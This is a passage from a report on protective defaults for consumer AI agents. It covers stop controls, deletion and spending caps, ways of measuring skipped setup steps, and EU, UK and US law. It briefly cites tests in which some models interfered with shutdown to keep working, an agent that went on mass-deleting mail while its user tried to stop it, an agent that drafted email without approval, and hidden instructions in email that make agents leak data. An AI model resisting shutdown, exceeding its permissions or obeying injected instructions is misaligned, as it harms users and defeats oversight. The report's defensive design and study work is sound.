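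The simplest way to make a stop control cover every action is to put it where all actions have to pass. If a checker outside the model holds the access tokens, as in the starting policy for permissions, pressing Stop can make it refuse every request. A forgotten helper might keep producing text, but it couldn't access the mailbox. The checker can't cancel a command that is already running, so the software still has to end that command directly.

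### What emergency stops on machines require

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, addresses a similar problem. It requires the stop to be available at all times and to override the machine's other functions. One person must be able to trigger it with a single action. After the button is released, the machine must stay stopped until it receives a separate, deliberate command to restart.

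Under the standard, operators shouldn't have to consider the consequences before pressing the button, so the designer has to work out in advance how the machine can stop safely. The emergency stop also doesn't replace guards and other protections, because people press it only after something has gone wrong.

A stop button on a portable control panel does nothing when the panel is disconnected, so the standard calls for measures to prevent people from confusing working buttons with inactive ones. A phone app has the same weakness when it loses its signal. The app should show that it can't reach the agent, and display "Stopped" only after the agent's software confirms that the agent has stopped.

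A related standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 doesn't qualify because a machine that still has power could move again.

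Cutting the power immediately can be more dangerous than a controlled stop. Without power, a heavy saw blade with an electric brake may spin for much longer, and an electromagnet carrying a steel plate will drop it. The EU AI Act similarly requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems in a safe state.

For an agent, the equivalent of power is access to accounts, files and devices. A category 0 stop would block all access at once. A category 1 stop would refuse new actions immediately, give the current one a few seconds to reach a safe point, and then block all access. A category 2 stop would pause the agent and leave its access intact.

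### Half-finished payments and file moves

Suppose an agent has pressed "Pay" for a £240 flight, and the user presses Stop before the airline's website responds. If the software cuts the connection, the payment may still go through, because the airline and the bank can complete it without the agent. The user wouldn't know whether she had bought the ticket. She might buy it again, or lack the booking reference she needs to cancel it.

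A controlled stop would wait perhaps ten seconds for the answer and record it. If none came, it would tell her that the result was unknown and that she should check with the airline before trying again. It would never retry the payment automatically. If the agent had only filled in the card details, there would be nothing to wait for and the stop could take effect at once.

Moving a file to another drive usually means copying it and then deleting the original. Interrupting the copy does little harm if the software deletes the original only after checking that the copy is complete. A controlled stop would finish the current file or remove the partial copy, then show the user which files had moved. A folder of 400 photos might end up split between two drives, but the user would still have every photo.

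It is difficult to decide what counts as the current action. One of the commands in Yue's screenshots included the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Letting that command finish would have defeated the purpose of stopping it. A controlled stop should therefore complete at most one payment or file, within a fixed time limit. Deleting and sending messages rarely need extra time, so they should stop at once.

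This works only if the software can detect where one item ends and the next begins. It can if the agent deletes mail through a tool that handles one message per request. If the agent writes its own command, as Yue's did, the software may only be able to kill the whole command, which is a good reason not to let a consumer agent delete mail that way.

### Pausing, stopping and revoking access

Users need three different controls, and the labels should make clear which one they are pressing.

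| | Pause | Stop | Revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Holds the current task where it is | Ends current and queued work, suspends schedules and blocks all actions | Cancels the agent's key to one account |
| What remains | The task, its schedule and the agent's access | The connections, which stay blocked until the user restarts the agent | Work in other accounts, and any data the agent has copied |
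| How to resume | One tap | A deliberate restart, then a new request | Signing in to the account again |
| When to use it | Something looks odd | The agent is doing harm | The user no longer wants the agent in that account |

Revoking an agent's access to accounts is a poor emergency stop. The user has to find the right account in a settings menu, and an agent that loses access to a mailbox may still be deleting files elsewhere. Revocation can also be slow, because some services accept an issued token until it expires, often about an hour later. It makes more sense to press Stop first and then decide which accounts to disconnect.

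A stop also shouldn't disconnect accounts automatically. If every false alarm meant signing in to five services again, people would hesitate before pressing the button, and ISO 13850 is meant to prevent that hesitation.

None of the three can recall an email that someone has received, take back an address disclosed to a stranger or restore a permanently deleted file. Whether a purchase can be refunded may depend on the shop. The agent's maker may also keep data the agent has already copied. For example, disconnecting a mailbox wouldn't have deleted the screenshots of it taken in ChatGPT's agent mode. OpenAI kept agent mode's screenshots until the user deleted the chat, and could then take up to 90 days to erase them.

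### How much an agent can delete before it stops

Suppose an agent is permanently deleting five messages a second. The user notices after 20 seconds, and the stop takes another three. The loss is the speed multiplied by the total time:

5 × (20 + 3) = 115 messages

A perfect, instant stop would have saved only 15 of them, because the other 100 were gone before she noticed. Yue, by contrast, had noticed by 6:00 and was still typing at 6:03. At five messages a second, she would lose another 900 messages in three minutes of failed attempts, though her agent's actual speed isn't known.

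Once the stop works, the remaining loss depends mostly on limits that apply before anyone presses it. The table assumes a mailbox of 10,000 messages and compares the attentive user with one who is asleep. The cap of 100 comes from the starting permissions policy.

| Protection | User stops the agent after 23 seconds | User is asleep all night |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 lost | 10,000 lost |
| Rate limit of one deletion a second | 23 lost | 10,000 lost |
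| Recoverable bin | 115 in the bin | 10,000 in the bin |
| Cap of 100 deletions | 100 lost | 100 lost |
| All three | 23 in the bin | 100 in the bin |

The rate limit gives the user time to react, so it doesn't help someone who is asleep. Even for an attentive user, the benefit depends on what alerts her. If she notices only after 100 messages have vanished, the slower agent takes 100 seconds to reach that point, and she loses 103 messages instead of 115. A notification when a bulk deletion begins would fix this. The limit slows her down only slightly, since clearing 100 newsletters would still take less than two minutes.

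The bin is the only one of these protections that makes the mistake reversible. It works only if the agent can't empty it and the user notices the mistake in time. Google lets organisations restore mail for 25 days after permanent deletion, according to *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, but someone with a personal account shouldn't count on that. The user should also be able to restore the whole batch at once from the agent's log, because picking 115 messages out of a full bin would be tedious.

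The cap saves 9,900 messages when the user is asleep, but only 15 when the user is paying attention. It has to count deletions across the whole mailbox because OpenClaw allows a session up to five active helper agents by default, and a separate cap of 100 for each helper and the main agent would permit 600 deletions. For the same reason, the rate limit needs to cover all the agents together.

Sent email can't be restored like a deleted file, but a delay can give the user time to stop it from going out. If the agent's messages wait in an outbox for 60 seconds, a user who presses Stop after 23 seconds will have sent none of them. For purchases, a spending cap matters more, because the seller decides whether to give a refund.

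### What the stop needs before the first action

The stop control should work as soon as the first account connects, without the user having to turn it on or pair a phone. Users who skip every optional screen should have the same stop button as everyone else.

Every device that can give the agent a task should also be able to stop it. Yue could start work from her phone but end it only at the computer. The stop button should appear in the phone app, on the website, in any chat service the agent uses, and in each notification about a running task. Notifications can't be the only route, because people can refuse them and may well do so when hurrying through setup.

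Pressing Stop shouldn't require a password, even on a locked phone, but restarting the agent should, much as only the owner's password can turn off a phone's theft lock. Somebody else in the household might then stop the agent by accident, but that would usually just delay a task.

The stop has to be independent of the model. In Palisade Research's 2025 tests, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to keep working on their task. The program that enforces the stop should therefore run with permissions the agent lacks, so that the agent cannot edit or end it. On a home computer, that program should also block the agent's changes if it loses contact with the service that relays the user's stop. Otherwise, a broken internet connection could leave the agent working on local files with no way for the user to halt it from a phone.

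Finally, the product should test the stop once during setup, before the agent can touch anything real. The test could work like this:

1. The software starts a practice job in an empty test folder, with one helper agent, one queued task and another task scheduled for a minute later.
2. It sends the user a notification with a Stop button.
3. The user presses the button. If she skips this step, the software triggers the stop itself.
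4. The software checks for two minutes that nothing else changes in the folder and that the checker refuses every request from the practice job.
5. It shows her that the stop worked and how long it took. If any part failed, the mailbox stays disconnected.

The third step matters because many people will skip the practice. The automatic version still shows that the stop works, though not that the user knows where to find it. Pressing the button once probably helps people learn where it is, but nobody seems to have tested this with agents.

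A later update could still break or remove the stop, as one of OpenClaw's January updates did with its stop button. The software should therefore repeat the automatic part of the test after every update and keep the agent from acting until it passes.

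## How can skipped setup steps be measured?

A company can test a stop control during setup without the user's help, but some controls work better with the user's input. A spending limit is one example, because only the user knows how much she can afford to lose. If a company makes such a step optional, it should measure how many people skip it and what their agents do without the control.

### What to record

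Six events describe what each user does at each step.

| Event | When the software records it |
|---|---|
| Shown | The screen has been visible for at least a second |
| Completed | The user saves an answer that turns the control on |
| Skipped | The user presses Skip or closes the screen, and setup continues |
| Postponed | The user presses "Remind me later" |
| Later completed | The user turns the control on after setup |
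| Later switched off | The user turns off a control that was active |

The software should also record the time of each event, the version of the screen, the agent's first action and whether each setting came from the user or the company. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a study of how websites opt out of AI training, shows why the source of a setting matters. It warns that a setting that looks like the website owner's decision may be the default of the company that supplied the website.

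"Shown" needs a careful definition. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a field study of cookie notices, counted everyone whose page had fully loaded, because the researchers couldn't measure how long people stayed. Its large "no action" group may therefore include people who left before reading anything.

Closing a screen should also be counted separately from pressing Skip, because people may misunderstand what closing does. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied the cookie banners that American participants saw while browsing. Closing the banner was the second most common response, after accepting all cookies. About 52% of participants thought closing it rejected cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance. Someone who closes a spending-limit screen might similarly believe the agent can't spend anything.

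### Four measures

These events, together with a count of the agent's actions, give four measures:

- **Skip rate** = users who continued without completing the step ÷ users shown the step
- **Share unprotected** = users without an active control ÷ all users
- **Time until protected** = time the control became active − time of the agent's first action, or zero if the control came first
- **Share of actions without protection** = actions taken while the control was off ÷ all actions the control would cover

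People who postpone a step count as skipping it until they complete it. The last measure includes actions taken before the user turned the control on and after they turned it off. For a spending limit, it should count only purchases, since thousands of harmless email searches would otherwise hide the purchases.

Suppose 10,000 people install an agent. Of these, 8,000 reach the spending-limit screen and 5,200 set a limit.

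Skip rate = 2,800 ÷ 8,000 = 35%

Share unprotected = 4,800 ÷ 10,000 = 48%

The difference comes from the 2,000 people who never saw the screen. Some may have closed the app once their mailbox was connected. Others may never have connected an account, so their agents could do nothing. If 1,000 people never connected an account, the company could reasonably leave them out, and the unprotected share would be 3,800 of 9,000, or 42%. The company should say which total it used.

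The time it takes users to become protected is easy to misreport. In this example, everyone who set a limit did so before the agent's first purchase, so their average time is zero. A company could publish that figure and leave out the 4,800 people who never set a limit. It would be more honest to publish the share of all users who are protected at the first action, after a week and after 30 days.

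Neither percentage shows how much the agents bought. Suppose that these were the purchases in the first 30 days:

| Users | Number | Average purchases | Total purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a limit | 5,200 | 2 | 10,400 |
| No limit, occasional buyers | 4,700 | 1 | 4,700 |
| No limit, heavy buyers | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 3.5 | 35,100 |

About 70% of purchases happened without a limit, and the 100 heavy buyers, who are 1% of users, made 57% of all purchases. If the company persuaded those 100 people to set a limit, the share of users without one would fall only from 48% to 47%, but the share of purchases made without one would fall from about 70% to 13%.

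The number of purchases is only a rough guide to risk. Frequent buyers might be shopkeepers who check every order, while an occasional buyer might lose a month's rent through one mistake. Measuring the money spent as well as the number of purchases would help.

### How the methods compare

Companies can count these events through telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker. Outsiders usually have to use other methods.

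| Method | What it can measure well | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Product telemetry | What users did at each step, and when | Misses people who refuse to share data; a control recorded as "on" may not work |
| Surveys | Reasons for skipping; comparisons between companies | People forget or misunderstand what they did |
| Internet scans | Agents that strangers can reach | Misses all other agents; can confuse defaults with choices |
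| Audits with test accounts | What a new user gets, and whether a control blocks what it should | Can't show what real users choose |
| Observed setup sessions | Where people hesitate or misunderstand | Few participants, who may take more care than usual |

Surveys are a poor way to count skipped steps. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) compared 122 people's survey answers with six weeks of their recorded behaviour. The answers matched the behaviour for only a few habits, mostly those requiring a specific, regular action. Setup happens once, and most people have little reason to remember it. The wording of a question can also change the result, as the conflicting router surveys suggest.

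Watching people set up an agent doesn't rely on their memory, but the situation is artificial. *Asking for a Friend* (2018) cites Google research in which the browser warnings that did best in surveys did not always do best with real users. Observed sessions are more useful for finding out why people skip a screen than for estimating how many do.

Researchers can run internet scans without the company's help, but scans work only for software that accepts outside connections, and their counts can differ widely, as they did for OpenClaw. A scan could find almost nothing about an agent like Muse, whose controls are inside Meta's cloud. Where scans work, *Who sets the consent signal?* suggests separating defaults from choices by grouping identical settings files and comparing them with the templates that companies supply. According to the same study, sites that refuse a crawler are missing from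 the data, so researchers who rely on crawls probably underestimate refusal.

Audits with test accounts are the best check on a company's own figures. In Michael and Roesner's tests, Claude created an email draft without approval, which telemetry that recorded only the setting would have missed.

No single method is enough, so a company could use telemetry to count skipped steps, test accounts to check that controls shown as on are active, and a few observed sessions to learn what people misunderstood.

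### When only some users share telemetry

Many products collect telemetry only from people who agree to it, and these people may differ from everyone else. *Differentially Private Propensity Scores for Bias Correction* (Chen, Hartmann and West, 2022) gives the example of a browser. People who refuse to share usage data probably care more about privacy, so they are more likely to use private browsing. A developer who counted only the people who share their data would underestimate how many people use private browsing.

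With agents, optional telemetry could bias the measured skip rate in either direction. The rate would be too high if privacy-minded users refused telemetry and set strict limits, or too low if people in a hurry pressed Skip on the telemetry request and on every safety screen after it.

Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 users share telemetry, and that 900 of those 3,000 have no spending limit. The company would report that 30% of users are unprotected, when the true figure is 48%. Without data on the other 7,000, it could conclude only that the true figure is between 9%, if all of them had set a limit, and 79%, if none had.

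Mozilla's *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011) measured this kind of bias. Mozilla had asked users of test versions of its Firefox browser to share performance data, and fewer than 3% agreed. Almost every copy of Firefox already sent Mozilla its startup time, which the shared data also included, so Mozilla could check whether the shared data was typical.

Mozilla drew 1,000 samples of about 20,000 records each and found no statistically significant difference in start-up times. Start-up times in the telemetry were about 2% shorter on average, with an uncertainty range from roughly 10% shorter to 6% longer. A simpler comparison suggested that they were about 20% shorter, with an even wider range. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a very large bias than against a moderate one.

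It is also weak evidence about agents, because start-up time depends mostly on the computer, while skipping a safety screen and sharing data both depend on the person. The same problem affects *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Beta Testers and Standard Users* (2018), which found that people who filled in a security company's questionnaire had similar hardware and software to those who ignored it. Nobody seems to have measured the bias for an agent's safety settings.

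An agent company could use Mozilla's method to measure skipped setup steps. If its servers enforce spending limits, they must already have a record of which users have one. The company can calculate the percentage of all users who have a limit and compare it with the percentage among users who share telemetry.

Chen and colleagues offer another method for when the company has no such record. The company sorts the people who share full data into groups, then collects one partly randomised answer from everyone else's device about which group its owner resembles. It can then give more weight to the groups that are scarce in the full data. But this can't correct for people who refuse to send even that one answer.

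### Counting without reading the task

The company can calculate all four measures without knowing what the user asked for. A record such as "purchase, limit off" is enough, without the shop, the item or the message that led to the purchase. Three techniques can protect even these records.

One way to measure skipped setup steps is to keep the counters on the user's device. The Go team's *Go Telemetry* describes this approach for the Go programming language's tools. By default, the tools count events on the developer's computer, combine them into weekly totals and upload nothing. If the developer opts in, the tools may upload only counters that have passed a public review, and anyone can see the combined results. The Go team estimates that about 16,000 participants are enough for its purposes. This design protects privacy, but the team warns that volunteers may be unusually experienced, which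 could bias the results.

The second technique, secure aggregation, lets a company learn a total without seeing the individual values. In a simplified version, a device whose control is off has the value 1. It picks a random number, say 58, and sends 58 to one server and −57 to another. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all devices. Adding the two sums gives the number of users whose control is off, but neither server's records reveal any one user's value unless they are combined with the other's.

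*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, by Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, is a proposed standard for this kind of system and was still a draft in October 2026. Firefox already uses the protocol. According to Mozilla's *Data Collection*, ISRG, a separate organisation, runs Firefox's server for the protocol, and the system adds random noise to protect people in small samples.

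Adding noise is the third technique. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about one person. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, each device randomises its own answer. For any two true values x and x′, and any set S of possible reports, the method must satisfy:

Pr(report in S, given x) ≤ e^ε × Pr(report in S, given x′)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. With ε = 1, a device can report its true setting 73% of the time and the opposite 27% of the time. Nobody can be sure that any one report is true, but the company can correct the total because it knows how often devices report the wrong setting.

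In the example, 4,800 of 10,000 users have no limit. The company would expect about 4,908 reports of "no limit", some of them false:

0.48 × 73.1% + 0.52 × 26.9% = 49.08%

Reversing the calculation gives the true figure:

(49.08% − 26.9%) ÷ (73.1% − 26.9%) = 48%

Chance would move the estimate by up to about two percentage points either way, which is accurate enough for a skip rate but useless for measuring rare harm. If one user in 500 suffers an incident, the same method with 24,000 users has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, six times the incident rate.

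Combining secure aggregation with noise added once to the total works better for rare events. At the same ε, the noise would usually change a count of 48 incidents by no more than two. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describe a Google system that combines the two and needs only one message from each device. Google is using it to check, without seeing the content, how well Android's safety software detects unwanted content.

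### Testing whether a default reduces harm

A low skip rate doesn't prove that a control prevents harm. The best way to test whether it does is to randomly choose which users get the control by default, so that careful users don't end up mostly in one group.

The company needs to define its measure of harm before the test. For a spending limit, this could be the share of users who report an unwanted purchase within 60 days. Other useful measures include files restored from the bin, emergency stops and money lost. The company should also count people who give up on the agent, since a default that drives them to a less safe product may not help them.

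Harm is much harder to measure than completion because incidents are rare. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give a common rule for the number of users needed in each group. For a yes-or-no outcome it becomes:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

Here p is the average of the two groups' rates and δ is the difference between them. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference.

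Suppose 0.2% of users have an incident without the control and 0.1% have one with it. Then p is 0.0015 and δ is 0.001:

n ≈ 16 × 0.0015 × 0.9985 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 24,000

The company would expect 48 incidents in one group and 24 in the other. Detecting a fall in the skip rate from 35% to 30% would take only about 1,400 users per group, which may tempt companies to measure only setup completion.

The figure of 24,000 applies only if nobody in the first group has the control and everybody in the second does, which is rarely true in a test of a default. If the limit halves the risk for everyone who has it, but 52% of the opt-in group set one themselves and 5% of the other group switch theirs off, the expected incident rates are 0.148% and 0.105%. The test then needs about 109,000 users per group.

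The company should compare all users according to the default they received. Comparing those who set a limit with those who didn't would bring back the original problem, because users would again be choosing their own group.

The measurement should also count users rather than tasks, because one person's tasks tend to resemble each other. A hundred tasks from one user therefore provide less information than one task each from 100 users. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment at Apple that seemed to need one week when they treated every session as independent, but needed four once they accounted for the similarity between sessions from the same user.

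A related mistake is to measure harm per purchase. If a strict default leads some people to stop shopping through the agent, that figure no longer includes them. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) describes the same problem at Snapchat, where people who don't use the camera have no camera delay to measure. Counting incidents per user keeps everyone in the measure, because someone who buys nothing counts as having no incidents.

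A company that plans to give everyone the control can still choose at random who gets it first, but many rollouts aren't randomized. In August 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code's automated reviewer the default on some subscription plans and left it optional for its largest business customers. That may have been sensible, since it gave administrators time to prepare, but comparing the plans would mix the reviewer's effect with differences between the customers, as would comparing volunteers with everyone else.

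Anthropic also tried to measure real harm by having a model rate the damage, from 0 to 10, in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm (a rating of at least 7) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions in which users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. This is more useful than a completion rate because it measures actual outcomes. But users weren't randomly assigned to the reviewer, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, so the gap may partly reflect the people and projects involved.

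### Is it fair to leave a group unprotected?

In the test with 24,000 users per group, the group without the limit would suffer about 24 more incidents than the group with it. If the company already expects the limit to work, it would be letting those users come to harm to confirm that it does.

Such a test is easiest to justify when the control is already opt-in, because the company takes nothing away from anyone and what it learns could protect millions of later users. But this justification weakens quickly, because the company could switch the control on for everyone today, so a delay of a few weeks during a rollout is easier to defend than a year without protection.

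Whether to run an experiment on users also depends on how uncertain the company is about a control's effect. A test account can show whether the software blocks permanent deletion without putting anyone's files at risk. No experiment should leave a group of users without a stop button. More approval prompts could make people safer or make them careless, and an experiment may be the only way to find out which.

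Companies have several alternatives to an unprotected group:

- They can compare two protective defaults, such as a spending limit of £50 and one of £200. Both groups have some protection, although the smaller difference between them means that the test needs more users.
- They can simulate the harm, as Yan and Anthropic did in their experiments on approval prompts.
- They can plant a harmless trap, such as a hidden instruction in a test mailbox, and see whether the agent or the person supervising it falls for it.

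Simulations are safer but less realistic, so a company may still need a test with real users. If it runs one, it should tell the users about the test, let any of them turn the control on, and decide in advance what result would end the test early. Someone outside the product team should watch the incident counts, because a team that wants a clear result may be slow to stop the test.

### Completion without understanding

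A company can raise its completion rate without making anybody safer by hiding the Skip button, preselecting a limit of £10,000 or showing the screen again until people give in. Farronato and colleagues found that moving "reject all" behind an extra click cut rejections by 17.8% on websites they asked people to visit and by 9.4% during ordinary browsing. Changing the order or colour of the buttons had much less effect.

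People may also accept a screen because it looks familiar. *Trained to accept?* reports an experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw different versions of a consent request. Fewer users consented when the wording made the choice sound voluntary, and the researchers concluded that many people had become used to accepting such requests without thinking.

The company should check what spending limits people choose. If 1,200 of the 5,200 users who completed the step entered £100,000, their limits would offer almost no protection. The skip rate would still be 35%, but the share of users without a useful limit would rise from 48% to 60%.

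Asking a random sample of users a short question would show whether they understood the setup screen. A week after setup, the agent could ask, "If I tried to spend £300 tonight, what would happen?" and offer three answers. Many wrong answers would suggest that the screen needs rewriting, even if most people completed it. Very short times on the screen are another warning sign, though some people read quickly and others leave the screen open without reading it.

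The company should also keep measuring after the first week, because a report that covered only setup would miss later changes in how users approve the agent's actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grows with experience.

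### A report that outsiders could check

Every six months, an agent's maker could publish one page with the following for each important control:

- its default for a new user, with the date and product version;
- the skip rate, if there is a setup step, and the share of all users without the control at the agent's first action and after 30 days;
- the share of relevant actions taken without the control, and how much of this came from the most active 1% of users;
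- the share of users who switched the control off;
- the number of incidents per 10,000 users, with the definition of an incident;
- how the company counted, including the share of users missing from the data.

Outsiders could check the first line by opening new accounts in several countries. They could check the other figures less directly, by recruiting a few hundred users who agree to show their settings. With 400 typical users, a result far from 48% would be suspicious, because chance would rarely move it by more than five percentage points. Volunteers are seldom quite typical, so an independent auditor should also rerun the company's calculation on the original counts.

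Outsiders can check a control that is on by default more easily than one that users have to set up. They can disprove a company's claim that every new user starts with a £50 limit by finding one new account that starts without it. If the company instead claims that 52% of users choose a limit, outsiders have to trust its data or collect their own.

Other parts of the software industry have tried similar reports. X's *Account Security* gives the share of active accounts with two-step login, which was 2.6% in the second half of 2021. X said it wanted other companies to publish the same information, but the page's most recent figures are still from that period. The *Secure by Design Pledge* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, suggests that companies publish how many customers use two-step login and how many products have default passwords. The pledge is voluntary and mainly covers business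 software, and CISA doesn't verify whether companies keep it.

No maker of a consumer agent appears to publish a regular report of this kind. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) looked for public information about 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents had agent-specific safety evaluations.

Anthropic has come closest, with occasional figures for Claude Code, a product mainly for programmers. It reported that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In separate research, it analysed about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people with a method designed to protect their privacy. Anthropic can evidently count such things at scale, but it chose which figures to release and when, and outsiders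 have no regular series to compare them with.

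## Does the law require protective default settings in AI agents?

European law already requires protective defaults in general terms, but none of the main laws in the EU, Britain or the United States appears to list what a consumer agent may do before its user has chosen anything. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose wording comes closest, won't apply in full until December 2027.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

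Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), manufacturers must supply products "with a secure by default configuration" and let users reset them to their original state. Manufacturers can agree to different terms only with a business customer for a tailor-made product. A consumer who clicks "I accept" therefore doesn't release the manufacturer from this duty.

The Act doesn't define "secure by default". Each manufacturer assesses its product's risks and decides what a secure configuration requires. The only default the Act describes in detail is automatic security updates, which must be on where applicable, with an easy way to opt out.

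Other requirements in the same list would also affect an agent's starting permissions. The product must process only the data its purpose requires, protect commands from manipulation the user hasn't authorised, and limit the damage from an incident. An email agent that can forward any message to any address from first use would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

The Act also requires products to be secure under conditions the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, including "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Skipping setup screens is highly foreseeable. But manufacturers must also tell users what measures are needed for secure use during setup, so the Act allows some steps to be left to users. A company could argue that completing its optional safety screen is one of those steps.

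If a hidden instruction in an email makes an agent leak a bank statement, that is plainly a security failure. It's less clear whether the Act covers mistakes that no attacker caused, such as an agent misreading a request and deleting the wrong folder. The Act defines an incident broadly enough that a regulator could include some of these mistakes, but its requirements mostly concern vulnerabilities and unauthorised access.

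#### Downloaded agents and cloud agents

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers software as well as hardware. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, official guidance gives apps as an example of standalone software that the Act can cover. But the user has to receive the software, so a program that people only access remotely is usually outside the Act, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains.

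The Act does cover cloud processing if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the downloaded product needs it to perform one of its functions. Muse's phone app would do very little without the virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so the Act would probably cover both. Someone who used Muse only through a website might not have the Act's protection, even though the agent, the mailbox and the risks would be the same.

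The European Union requires a more demanding assessment for products it lists as important, including browsers, operating systems, password managers and "smart home general purpose virtual assistants". An agent built into a browser could therefore get more scrutiny than a standalone email agent, even one that can do more harm.

Free software that nobody makes money from is mostly exempt. Whether OpenClaw qualifies would depend on whether its developers make money from it, for example by charging for a related service. An organisation that only supports such a project has lighter duties and faces no fines under the Act.

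#### When the duties begin

The EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since September 11, 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties, including secure defaults, apply from December 11, 2027. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects regulators to rely on it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

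A product already on the market by December 2027 has to meet the default-settings rule only after a "substantial modification", such as an update that changes its intended purpose. Agents change so often that this exemption may not last long. Manufacturers may also release unfinished software for testing without full compliance, if they label it clearly and limit the testing period. Companies often call new agents "previews", so regulators will have to decide how long a preview can last. The maximum fine for breaking the main security requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

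### Oversight and stopping under the AI Act

Of the provisions in these laws, Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a stop control. People overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the company has to help them guard against trusting it too much.

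Most consumer agents aren't high-risk under the Act. The category covers AI intended for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. An agent sold to screen job applicants would be high-risk, but a general email agent normally wouldn't be, even though it could delete all of its owner's email.

Duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU also postponed these in an amendment that took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now begin on December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same 2027 date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

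Even where Article 14 applies, it doesn't require anything like the setup test proposed earlier for a stop control. The company may build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to put in place. Article 14 would still be a useful model for a consumer rule because it describes what the stop must achieve without prescribing its design.

### Data protection by default

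The strongest rule already in force is Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It requires companies to process, by default, "only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose". The requirement limits how much data they collect, how they use it, how long they keep it and who can see it. It covers cloud services as well as downloaded software. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

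Regulators have used Article 25 of the GDPR against unsafe defaults. In September 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million, partly because children's accounts were public by default, even though the children could make them private.

Muse's default access to Android notifications looks vulnerable to the same argument. A user who asks Muse to book a restaurant doesn't need it to read her sister's Signal messages. Meta could reply that Muse reads notifications to give useful reminders. That reply would show the main weakness of Article 25, which is that a company can call more data necessary by describing its agent's purpose more broadly. Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that agents pursuing open-ended goals strain the law's assumptions about consent and purpose.

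Ireland's Data Protection Commission has begun to act on AI agents. On December 4, 2026, its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) announced that several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools, and had now committed not to. The statement also raised the issue of people who write to someone who uses an agent. These people probably don't know that software is reading their messages, and they can't be asked for permission when the agent is set up.

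The statement concerns AI training, so it doesn't determine what an agent may read or send on its first day. It also reminds people of their right to opt out and encourages them to learn how each company's opt-out works. Some of the protection therefore depends on users finding a setting, as it did with the old advice about router passwords.

Article 25 also protects little besides personal data, so it wouldn't stop an agent from buying an expensive flight. The GDPR's separate security rule covers accidental loss of personal data, so it might apply to a deleted mailbox. But that rule requires "appropriate" security and doesn't mention approval prompts or a stop button.

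### Britain's connected-product rules

Britain's product security law almost certainly doesn't cover an agent sold as software alone. It regulates physical products that can connect to the internet or a network, along with some of the software they need. It could cover an agent built into a smart speaker, but not one downloaded to a laptop, and laptops are themselves exempt.

Coverage would add little protection anyway, because the three duties concern only passwords, reporting security flaws and update periods. A smart speaker could meet all three and still ship with permission to order groceries without asking the user. The UK GDPR, which kept Article 25, is more useful.

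### US consumer-protection law

The United States has no general federal rule on default settings, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Two older cases involved problems similar to the one with agents.

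In 2011 the FTC sued FrostWire, the maker of a file-sharing app for Android phones. Soon after installation, the app shared photos, videos and other files from the phone with strangers unless the user changed the default settings. The FTC called this design unfair. FrostWire settled and agreed not to use such defaults.

The other case concerned permission that lasted longer than people realised. After a parent entered a password to approve one purchase in an iPhone game, Apple let children keep buying for 15 minutes without it. The FTC objected that Apple hadn't told parents this, and in 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million. "Allow Always" on an agent also extends permission beyond a single action, but without the 15-minute limit.

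These settlements show what the FTC has been willing to pursue, but they don't bind other companies. The agency usually acts after people have been harmed, and its priorities change with its leadership. States have similar consumer-protection laws, and many let individuals sue.

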